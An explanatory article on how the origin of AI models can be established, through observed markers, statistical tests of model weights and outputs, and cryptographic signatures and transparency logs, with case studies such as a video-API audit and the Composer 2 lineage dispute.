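# Observation and cryptographic attestation as evidence of where an AI model came from

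## What is the difference between noticing a marker, checking it and signing a record?

The provenance of an AI model is where it came from: its parent models, training data, training process and maker. A model is a set of files containing millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the files can copy them, rename them or train them further, and the files may keep no trace of that history. Many customers never have the files. They send requests over the internet to a company's programming interface, or API, and receive text, images or video in return, relying on the seller to tell them which model produced the output.

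A company may say that it trained a model from scratch or that it kept copyrighted books out of the training data, and most companies publish their models' scores on standard tests. Someone who doubts such a claim can look for traces of the model's history, run a defined test on a trace or a document, or ask for a signed record from the time of the event. These methods differ in who has to cooperate, when they have to be done, how they can fail and whom the doubter has to trust.

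### Noticing, checking and signing

Noticing a marker, or passive observation, means inferring a model's origin from markers, without the maker's help or a signed record. A marker is any feature that hints at origin, such as a name in a file, a metadata tag or a statistical pattern in the weights. For example, an engineer might open a model's configuration file and find the name of a rival's model. The method is appealing because it needs nobody else's cooperation and can be used years after the training run. However, its error rate is unknown, because the engineer has no figure for how often employees copy a configuration file from a tutorial or delete a name from a file where it belonged. The conclusion rests on the engineer's judgement and on the assumption that nobody planted or removed the marker.

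Checking, or verification, is a defined test of whether a marker or record is what it appears to be, with a known error rate or a cryptographic guarantee. A statistical test might wrongly flag one unrelated model in a thousand as a copy. A cryptographic check gives a wrong result only if someone completes a computation that nobody knows how to do in a useful amount of time. The test usually takes place after the event. Some tests need the maker's help and others don't. A researcher can compare two sets of public weights without the maker's help, but a mathematical proof about secret training data has to come from the party that holds the data. That party is the prover, and whoever checks the proof is the verifier. The verifier has to trust the design of the test, the people who measured its error rate, and the source of any material used for comparison.

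Signing a record means that a party to the event writes down what happened, at the time, and attaches a signature that others can check later. This requires the maker's cooperation, and a training run that ended without such a record can't be given one afterwards. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) advises model producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. The typical error is a false or incomplete record with a valid signature, so anyone who relies on the record has to trust the signer.

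*Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detecting machine-written text, makes much the same distinction for documents. A detector can examine only the style of the finished prose. Drafts, notes and supervised writing sessions preserve evidence from the writing process, though people can manipulate some of those too.

A single document often mixes these acts. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that draws up inventories of running AI systems. It labels each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, which roughly means that somebody stated it, the tool worked it out, or the tool could not settle it. A reader who saw the inventory without those labels would easily mistake an inference for a record.

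The table below applies noticing, checking and signing to weights, training data and evaluation results. The signing entry for training data comes from *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes tying signed training claims to the exact bytes of a finished model. The other signing entries follow the kinds of claim that the Coalition for Secure AI lists. Two of the checking entries are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about its private inputs. Balan, Learney and Wood surveyed such proofs for single stages of a model's life in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), and knew of no system that linked them all the way from raw data to a model's answers.

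| | Noticing | Checking | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A configuration file still carries another model's name | A user recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the maker's list | The maker signs a list of hashes covering every file in the model |
| Training data | The model reproduces a long passage from a particular book | The maker proves, without showing the data, that training used a dataset it had committed to | The maker signs the datasets' identifiers and hashes, tied to the model's own hash |
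| Evaluation results | Users find the model much weaker than its advertised score | The maker proves, without showing the weights, that a committed model reached the score | A tester signs a claim that the model reached a given score on a named benchmark |

### Hashes, commitments, signatures, certificates and logs

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the file is a hundred-gigabyte model or a one-line note. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a file that matches a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. A user who downloads a model can therefore compute its hash and compare it with the expected value. *Caleta* (2026), which describes software for running language models on one's own computer, points out that this comparison is only as secure as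 the way the user obtained the expected value. If an attacker replaces both the model and the hash printed beside it on a web page, the two will still match.

A company can use a commitment to fix its training data on record without revealing it. In a simple version, the company appends a long random number to the dataset, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Later it can "open" the commitment by giving the dataset and the number to a regulator, who repeats the calculation. According to Balan and colleagues, such a scheme must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the company cannot later open it to different data. Hiding requires the random number because anyone who guessed the dataset could otherwise confirm the guess by hashing it. Showing that the company trained on that dataset takes a further proof.

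A digital signature links a file to an identified signer. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the steps. The signer first obtains a private key, which must stay secret for the scheme to work, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer typically hashes it and feeds the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm, which outputs the signature. The recipient hashes the file again and runs a second algorithm on the new hash, the signature and the public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone without the private key made the signature. NIST does not expect the algorithms in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for records that people may want to rely on decades from now.

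The recipient still has to find out whose public key it is. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be, in NIST's example, the President of the United States, and the signature will still verify. A certificate, a small file containing the key owner's identity and public key, addresses this problem. A certification authority, an organisation the recipient already trusts, signs the file after confirming who owns the key.

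Authorities make mistakes, and some are dishonest. A transparency log is a public record to which entries can be added but not quietly altered or removed, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such logs for the certificates that websites use. The log's operator hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and goes on pairing until a single value remains, the root, which the operator signs. In their example the log has seven entries. Call the hashes of its first four entries a, b, c and d, and let l be the combined hash of the other three. Then:

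g = Hash(a, b)  
h = Hash(c, d)  
k = Hash(g, h)  
root = Hash(k, l)

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies c, g and l. The verifier hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get h, combines h with g to get k, combines k with l, and compares the result with the signed root. A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. When the log held four entries, its root was k, so anyone with l can confirm that the new root contains the old one unchanged. Both proofs stay short as the log grows. For a log of a million entries, a proof of growth needs at most 21 hashes.

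The log helps a website's owner notice a false certificate for the site, but it does not stop an authority from issuing one. Laurie and colleagues also concede that an operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so users must still treat each log as a trusted third party. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), an internet standard, extends the idea from certificates to signed statements about any product in a supply chain. The log returns a receipt for each statement, and a recipient can check the receipt offline.

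### Two meanings of "attestation"

Writers use "attestation" for two different things. Birkholz and colleagues quote two official American definitions and advise people to say which they mean. In one, from guidance on software supply chains, attestation is a statement that somebody has shown that certain requirements are met. In the other, which concerns hardware, a device signs measurements that it has stored securely, and whoever asked for them validates the signature and the measurements.

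A signed statement is a claim about an artifact, bound to the artifact's hash and signed by an identified party. The signer can be a person or a firm and can assert anything, including that a model is safe. A hardware attestation is much narrower. It is a report, signed by a key inside a chip, of what code and data a protected part of the computer had loaded. The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, separates three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. For instance, a bank's computer might refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. Relying on a firm's signed statement means trusting the firm, whereas relying on a hardware attestation means mainly trusting the chip's maker and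 the chip's physical security.

### What a valid signature leaves open

*Witnessd* (2026), a proposal for proving how a document came about, gives the example of Alice, who signs a text with her private key. The signature proves that she possesses the key and stands behind the content. She could still have generated the text with a language model, made up a series of earlier drafts afterwards and signed each of those as well, and every signature would be valid.

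Signed records about AI systems have the same gap. *AEX* (2026) proposes that API providers sign a record linking each request to the output that the customer received. The record proves that a trusted issuer signed that link, which *AEX* treats as a narrower claim than the exact identity of the model. The proposal therefore still includes fingerprinting, which can detect that an API seems to serve a different model from the one advertised. Passive observation thus remains useful even where signed records exist, because it can reveal a contradiction that the signer would not voluntarily disclose.

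A signature can also become misleading over time. Birkholz and colleagues note that it may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable, and may stop verifying on its expiry date even though the item is still sound.

Several manufacturers build their cameras to support C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity under which a device or program attaches a signed description of origin to a media file. This assumes that a camera holding the key will sign only authentic photographs. In September 2025, a member of an online photography forum demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III would also sign images that were not authentic. Nikon suspended the service, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. It then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued up to then, as Digital Camera World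 reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking all the certificates also removed the backing from honest photographers' pictures.

The Coalition for Secure AI's advice allows for the possibility that signers may lie. Consumers first decide whether they trust the identity behind a claim, then check the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, they trust that identity less. Transparency logs help because a signer cannot quietly withdraw a statement. This approach is reasonable when the seller is a large company that expects to sell models for years, but it offers much less protection when the seller has no reputation to lose or nobody discovers the lie.

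### An audit of nineteen video models

Commercial video generation shows how noticing, checking and signing work in a real market. For their November audit, *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), Haocheng Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, Peking University and Tsinghua University bought 605 clips from 19 models through a single gateway, OpenRouter. Clips cost between $0.13 and $1.17. At the four vendors they compared, the cheaper tiers sold for 25 to 79 per cent less than the premium ones, which gives a reseller a motive to deliver the cheap product under the expensive name. The researchers examined whether a buyer could detect this substitution, and did not catch anyone making it.

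Repeating a request does not help. The team sent 18 pairs of identical requests, with the same random seed, about three hours apart, and no pair produced results similar enough to pass a threshold set in advance.

Using passive observation of raw files from six of the models, a classifier named the correct model for 83.9 per cent of clips, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It used every available detail of how the files were packaged and encoded. Removing the provenance tags barely changed its accuracy (83.3 per cent), and moving the video into a clean container lowered it to 77.5 per cent. After the team re-encoded all the clips in the same way, accuracy fell to 45.3 per cent. Re-encoding was not the only change, because the classifier in that last test had only statistics such as bit rates and packet sizes to work with. A reseller also controls the packaging and can rewrite it.

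Classifiers trained on the pixels of re-encoded clips told most vendors apart, but they did barely better than chance at separating Wan 3.0 from Wan 3.0 Prime, two tiers of one Alibaba model. The cause is unclear because the labels came from the gateway. The tiers may produce similar-looking clips, they may share a generator, or the gateway may have swapped one for the other during the experiment.

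Mei and colleagues conclude that no such classifier should support an accusation, and their arithmetic is persuasive. Suppose a reseller swaps 10 per cent of clips and a buyer inspects 30. The chance that at least one of the 30 is a substitute is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8 per cent, so a buyer who wants to catch 95 per cent of such resellers has to act on a single flagged clip. To also accuse fewer than 1 per cent of honest resellers, the buyer needs a false-alarm rate per clip, q, that satisfies 1 − (1 − q)³⁰ ≤ 0.01, so q can be at most about 0.0335 per cent. To establish a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, the buyer would have to test 8,943 honest clips from each model without a false alarm.

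For signed metadata, the audit separates four levels of assurance:

1. Valid signature: the signature checks out, and the file has not changed since the signer made it.
2. Trusted signer: the certificate leads back to an organisation that the buyer's policy accepts.
3. Signed claim matching the order: the model or tier named in the metadata is the one the buyer ordered, and the clip does not duplicate one already billed.
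4. Internal computation: the weights, the number of processing steps, the internal resolution and the numerical precision that actually produced the clip.

Of the 19 models, 18 attached metadata. Eight used C2PA and ten used GB 45438, a Chinese labelling standard. The GB 45438 tags identified only the vendor, and the team could not test their integrity codes because it had no keys. Only one vendor, BytePlus, authenticated claims about model tiers under the team's policy. All 187 of its audited files, which came from three tiers of its Seedance model, verified.

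xAI's clips illustrate the distance between a valid signature and a trusted signer. Each of 142 clips from its Grok Imagine models came with its own self-signed certificate, so no outside authority had confirmed the owner of any of the keys, and both tiers carried the same product name. BytePlus itself passes partly because of a choice the authors made. Its certificates lead to an authority on Mozilla's list for e-mail and absent from C2PA's own trust list, and a stricter buyer could turn every one of the 187 files away.

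Where signed tier claims were available, they revealed substitutions that classifiers could not. The team constructed 100 cases in which unaltered output from a cheaper Seedance tier stood in for premium output, and the signed tier name exposed all of them. But in small trials of at most three clips per vendor, ordinary re-encoding, or just moving the video to a new container, removed all the C2PA data. A buyer with such a file can demand the original but can't prove anything from the copy. The Seedance metadata also contained no prompt or other mark of the individual request, so a reseller could send one customer's genuine clip to another and the signature would still be valid.

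The sample is limited because nine of the 19 models contributed only one clip each and practices were still changing. When the team bought from six models again eight days later, clips from one now carried a new, self-signed manifest. No file established what computation the vendor ran internally, and a larger sample would not have changed that finding. A signature can authenticate what the vendor claimed about the clip, but the buyer cannot see what happens on the vendor's servers. If BytePlus had run a cheaper process and signed the result under the premium name, the file would have passed every check on signature, signer and order.

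## Can a model's ancestry be established without its maker's help?

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. Within hours a developer who posts as Fynn was inspecting the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers and came across this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

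Anysphere makes Cursor. Kimi K2.5 is a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download the model's weights. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", meaning reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* places the string in a request sent by Cursor's software, while *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by the blogger cozypet (2026), places it in the reply. Either way, the name came from Cursor's own system.

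### What the Composer 2 identifier showed

Taken alone, the name Kimi K2.5 in the string showed only that someone had named a model after it, and the label could have been out of date. The string also included a training method and what looks like a date, 17 March, in the week of the launch, which made descent from Kimi K2.5 the most likely explanation. Nothing in the string indicated the first stage of further training described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a long stretch on mostly code before the reinforcement learning.

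The discovery also depended on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. Cursor could also have renamed the model, as Fynn remarked.

According to cozypet, Yulun Du of Moonshot then found that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, was identical to Kimi's. This made it more likely that Composer 2 descended from Kimi, but a company can adopt another model's tokenizer and train its own weights from scratch. Cursor offered Composer 2 inside its own products rather than as a download, so outsiders had no weights to compare.

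Statements from Cursor and Moonshot settled much more than any marker in the traffic could have, including whether Cursor had permission to use the model. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the Kimi base within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving it out of the announcement "a miss", as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

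Cursor's admission that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi is credible because it embarrassed Cursor and matched Moonshot's account. Outsiders still have to take the finer details on trust. Robinson put the base model's contribution at about a quarter. VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) interpreted this as a quarter of all the computing behind the finished model, while The Decoder interpreted it as a quarter of the pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) could name Kimi as the base the same day.

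*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts nearly three million model repositories, and that its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. The paper cites an earlier measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there had no documented parent.

### Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

If a model's weights are public, a tester can look for fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines these as patterns already present in a model, unlike watermarks, which somebody embeds on purpose. The maker therefore doesn't need to have planned for the test. It is hard to decide how much resemblance indicates shared ancestry, because unrelated models with the same design also have a good deal in common.

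*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models' weights are independent. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn, is that they are. Training normally starts from random numbers, and the test treats only those starting numbers as random. Two models that started from separate random numbers therefore count as independent, even if their makers used the same training data.

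To calculate how surprising a resemblance would be under that hypothesis, the team uses a symmetry in language models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute a number and pass it on. Their order is arbitrary, so if units 5 and 900 trade places and keep their connections, the model still computes the same thing. The order in the finished model comes from the random numbers it had before training. If the developer had started with the same numbers in a different order, ordinary training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. The developer was therefore just as likely to end up with any reshuffled version. Statisticians call these versions exchangeable copies, and the team can make them by shuffling the units instead of training new models.

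The test of model A against model B then goes as follows:

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that is higher when two models are more alike. One choice is the distance between corresponding weights, added up over the layers, with a minus sign in front.
2. Compute it for A and B.
3. Make T reshuffled copies of A and compute it for each copy and B.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high as A itself) / (T + 1).

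If the models are independent, B is no more likely to resemble A in its original order than in any other, so A's score is equally likely to take any rank among the copies' scores. With 99 copies, unrelated models give p = 0.01 in only one test in a hundred. If B descends from A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and only A's original order lines up with B's.

A test with 99 copies cannot give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster statistic. It pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, choosing the best set of pairs overall, and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. Its distribution for independent models is known in advance, so it needs no copies, and the results for separate layers can be combined into one p-value.

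The team ran these tests on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same seven-billion-parameter Llama design. All 69 related pairs produced very small p-values. One derivative of Llama 2, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2, yet the p-value for that pair was too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. For Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with a similar design, the three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.26, 0.36 and 0.71. The method also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

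These tests amount to verification, and their protection against false accusation holds whatever the maker of the second model did. Detection is less secure, because the exact tests assume that both models have the same architecture and that nobody rearranged the second model's units after training. For other cases the team built a more robust test, which matches the units of the two models by their responses to the same text. It does this twice, using different sets of internal signals, and checks whether the results agree. There is no mathematical proof of its error rate, but on 141 independent pairs its output behaved as a p-value should. It still detected descent after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also locate the shared parts, and the team identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

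To check whether such a test would give a false positive on two very similar training runs, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and data order. Across four checkpoints and four statistics, the lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many results.

A tiny p-value shows that the weights of models A and B share a history, but not whether A came from B, B from A, or both from a third model. Answering that requires release dates and documents.

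### Pangu, Qwen and modelDNA

A public dispute in July 2025 shows the difficulty of relying on a measure that lacks an exact error rate. An anonymous group, HonestAGI, compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. For each layer, it calculated the standard deviation of the weights in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. It then compared how these values varied from the first layer to the last in each model. The correlation between the two curves was 0.927, where 1 would mean an identical shape, while unrelated pairs of models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that Pangu derived from Qwen. The group's online repository went offline, and the argument continued in the international press. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun the calculations.

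The correlation was a good reason to investigate, and Huawei's denial does not explain it. But the background range covers only the unrelated pairs that somebody happened to measure, so it does not give the probability that two independent teams with similar designs and training recipes would reach 0.927. Their models might well resemble each other more than a typical unrelated pair does. The exchangeable copies avoid this problem because they provide a fair comparison generated from the model itself. On the evidence that Bin Adil and Aamir report, the accusation against Huawei has been neither proven nor refuted.

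They built modelDNA partly in response to this dispute. It reads samples amounting to 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, in place of the full 15 gigabytes, and compares them with a database of 37 base models. A scan takes about two minutes. The tool combines four signals:

- the curve of standard deviations across layers that HonestAGI had used
- the small vectors of scaling factors and offsets, whose values tend to survive heavy training
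- samples of the large weight matrices, taken at the same positions in both models and compared directly
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which summarise how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs and do not change when someone reorders or rotates its contents

A statistical model turns the four signals into a probability of descent. If one signal is unavailable, modelDNA fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that a gap does not count as evidence of copying. It reports a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the verdict is "suggestive, not conclusive". If two candidate parents from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they regard a false accusation as worse than a missed derivative, which is sensible for a tool whose results strangers will post online.

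The paper's benchmark takes its answers from publishers' own documentation, because the tool is meant to audit the parent field on Hugging Face. It contains 13 true parent pairs and 107 hard negatives, which are pairs of models from different families. All 13 true pairs scored above 0.94, all 107 negatives fell below the reporting threshold, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. The paper incorrectly describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, since the strongest negative scored 0.66, which counts as suggestive under the paper's own rule.

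A perfect score on so few pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the pairs were independent draws, 107 negatives without an error would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8 per cent, and 13 successes out of 13 with a detection rate as low as 79 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same models recur in many of the pairs.

Two further cases were outside the scored set. SOLAR-10.7B is a documented derivative whose makers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA returned "no match" because the layer counts differed. For a heavily compressed copy, it returned no verdict, although it ranked the true parent first. The paper also acknowledges published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust. These attacks disproved the assumption that a pattern which survives ordinary fine-tuning will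 also survive deliberate attempts to hide it.

The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge, a model that someone made by blending the weights of several others. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the merged model's samples are roughly the same blend of its parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the samples from the merged model, each x is the samples from one candidate parent, and each α is that parent's share. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The user also has to supply the right candidates. In a test on another model that left out its true parent, the calculation spread the shares over more distant ancestors.

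### Tests that need only a model's outputs

None of this works for a model like Composer 2, whose weights stay on a company's servers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the answers that a suspect model returns. They send the same random prompts to the suspect and to its possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. For T prompts, the similarity is:

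μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so the researchers measure how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

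On two collections with more than 600 models in all, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive verdicts were correct (precision), and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of true derivatives (recall).

Precision fell as the number of prompts rose. More data usually makes a statistical test more accurate, but here it also picked up weaker resemblances unrelated to descent. Two medical models that learned from similar material can agree with each other more often than either agrees with a general-purpose control. A low p-value in this test rules out only coincidence in the sampling of prompts. For the same reason, the choice of controls strongly affects precision. With four random controls, it dropped to 55 per cent on the smaller collection and below 10 per cent on the more varied one. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test the method against makers who were trying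 to evade detection.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in comparing outputs, which they used as a baseline for their weight tests. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did.

Agreement between outputs is also symmetrical, so it cannot show which model is the parent. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer the direction of descent from log-likelihoods, which measure the probability a model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises that probability for the training examples, and a child inherits the increase from its parent. If one model does better than another on exactly one task and about equally on the rest, it is probably the child. On 25 small family trees the team built for the test, its main method identified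 the right parent 74 per cent of the time with the actual training examples, and 56 per cent with similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time in most of the trees. The team assumed that the tester knew the original base model and the full list of training tasks, which an outsider often would not.

### Using the order of the training data

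Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, obtain exact p-values from outputs. They call the developer of the original model Alice and the person with the suspect model Bob. The title compares language models to palimpsests, manuscripts written over erased text, because models retain late training examples better than early ones. Alice knows the order of her model's training examples. If Bob's model descends from hers, it should on average assign slightly higher probability to her later examples than to her earlier ones.

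The test statistic is the rank correlation between the log-likelihood that Bob's model assigns to each example and the example's position in Alice's training run. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the team can reduce this noise by subtracting the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same example. If Alice shuffled her data at random, as developers commonly do, an independent model's log-likelihoods are unrelated to the order, and the distribution of the correlation for such a model is known exactly. Similar training data therefore cannot produce a false alarm, which is a clear advantage over counting matching outputs.

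The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they became statistically clear over many examples. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, and obtained p-values of about one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia derivatives came from models that had become much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text.

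The test also exposed a probable mistake in the documentation of a well-known research model. Pythia-2.8b-deduped is labeled as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its responses matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Alice can test Bob's model with no help from him beyond access to it, but anyone else who wants to run the test needs Alice to reveal the order of her training data. Few companies publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could reveal the order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles. A third party would still have to trust that this was the real order, so a signed record made during training would be valuable even though the test can be run afterwards.

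The task is much harder when Alice cannot query Bob's model and has only text that he has published. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values. Another needed only 320 tokens in an experiment with tiny models, but it requires Alice to repeat the last part of her training run several times on reshuffled data.

### What an ordinary API customer can find out

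*What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) gives the auditor fewer advantages. The auditor uses a normal API, does not choose the prompts and has no planted fingerprint to look for. The study covers 182 model variants in six families. To tell a known model's descendants from other members of the same family, Kim and Lee compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same text. This requires the API to return, with each token, the log-probability the model assigned to it.

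They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. At 0.85, the test would put about 15 in every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

The signal disappears without the log-probabilities, though an auditor who knows the prompts can still compare the text. The signal cannot identify which derivative is running or reconstruct a family tree, and it does not survive adversarial system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. Kim and Lee recommend that providers return the one log-probability per token as a low-burden form of transparency. They conclude that the evidence is fit for triage, or deciding whom to investigate further, but not strong enough for enforcement.

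### How many flagged models are really derivatives?

Even a fairly good test produces many false accusations when true derivatives are rare. Suppose a company searches 1,000 models, of which 10 are unlicensed derivatives of its own. If its test detects 90 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models, it will flag about 9 derivatives and 10 other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
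|---|---|---|---|
| True derivatives | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other models | about 10 | about 980 | 990 |

About 19 models are flagged, and slightly more than half of them are innocent. In general, if a fraction π of the models are derivatives, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then:

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the search above, this gives 48 per cent. If the company had tested a single model because other evidence made descent as likely as not, the same formula with π = 0.5 would give 99 per cent. This is partly why an identifier like the one in Composer 2's traffic is useful. It may prove little alone, but it greatly raises the probability of descent after a later positive test.

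Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. In the larger of the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so the precision they reported would fall in a search where only one model in a hundred was a derivative. The benchmark for modelDNA does not rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent, which in this example would mean almost 30 false accusations. That rate applies to each pair of models, so a scan against 37 possible parents has 37 chances of producing a false match.

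An exact test with a threshold of one in a hundred million largely avoids this problem, since 990 unrelated models would almost never produce a false alarm. Errors are then more likely to come from things the p-value does not measure, such as a mislabelled file, a reference model that was not independent, or improperly shuffled data.

The company could also run a second test on the 19 flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 8 true derivatives and 0.1 non-derivatives would remain flagged. But two tests that compare outputs will probably make the same mistake about a pair of models with similar training data, so the second test should use different evidence.

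### What counts as a derivative?

Some disputes would continue even with perfect measurements, because people disagree about which models count as related. Nearly everyone accepts that a fine-tuned copy is a derivative. The main disagreement concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count student and teacher as independent if they started from separate random numbers. Cisco, the network-equipment company, counts them as related in its *Model Provenance Constitution*, a set of definitions it published with its fingerprinting tool. Two careful examiners using these different definitions could therefore give opposite answers about the same pair of models.

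Cisco's position is awkward because the document bases provenance on the history of a model's weights, yet includes the relationship between a teacher model and its student, in which no weights are transferred. The practical argument for including it is that a student may pick up its teacher's biases or weaknesses, and a security team would want to know. Someone enforcing a licence on the weights might reasonably prefer a narrower definition that excludes it.

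The document also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not establish descent, including a shared architecture, vocabulary or random seed. By this standard, the identical tokenizer in Composer 2 would not have been enough. The list also excludes models of different sizes in the same family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. This exclusion needs to be applied carefully, because Meta used layers from Llama 3.1-8B to initialize Llama 3.2-3B, and Cisco's rules treat inherited weights as descent. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels models "independent" by default, for much the same reason that Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold.

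Weight tests cannot detect distillation, in which a student model is trained until its answers resemble a teacher's. The student starts from its own random numbers or from a third model's weights, so the order of its hidden units has no connection with the order in the teacher. The teacher's answers are training data, and an independence test is designed to give the same results whatever the training data contained. More samples or a stricter threshold would not help. Because an accusation of distillation is a claim about training data, a clean result from modelDNA does not rebut it.

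Comparing models' behaviour might reveal ancestry that comparing their weights cannot, but similar behaviour has many possible causes. Cisco and VAIL, a research partner, examined Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA documents that it built some Nemotron models from Qwen weights and others from its own or Meta's. Cisco's tool compared weights, while VAIL's compared behaviour. Qwen models made up 12.0 per cent of Cisco's catalogue and 20.9 per cent of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotron models. In VAIL's larger catalogue the figures were 14.9 and 28.1 per cent.

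The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different evidence and the correct answer was already known. Still, most of the closest matches were not Qwen models, so these group averages could not establish the ancestry of any single model. Cisco and VAIL note that shared data, a common teacher or the same training objective can also make two models behave alike. If a model had no documentation, a behavioural match could reflect any of these causes or inherited weights.

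## What does a signature on model weights prove?

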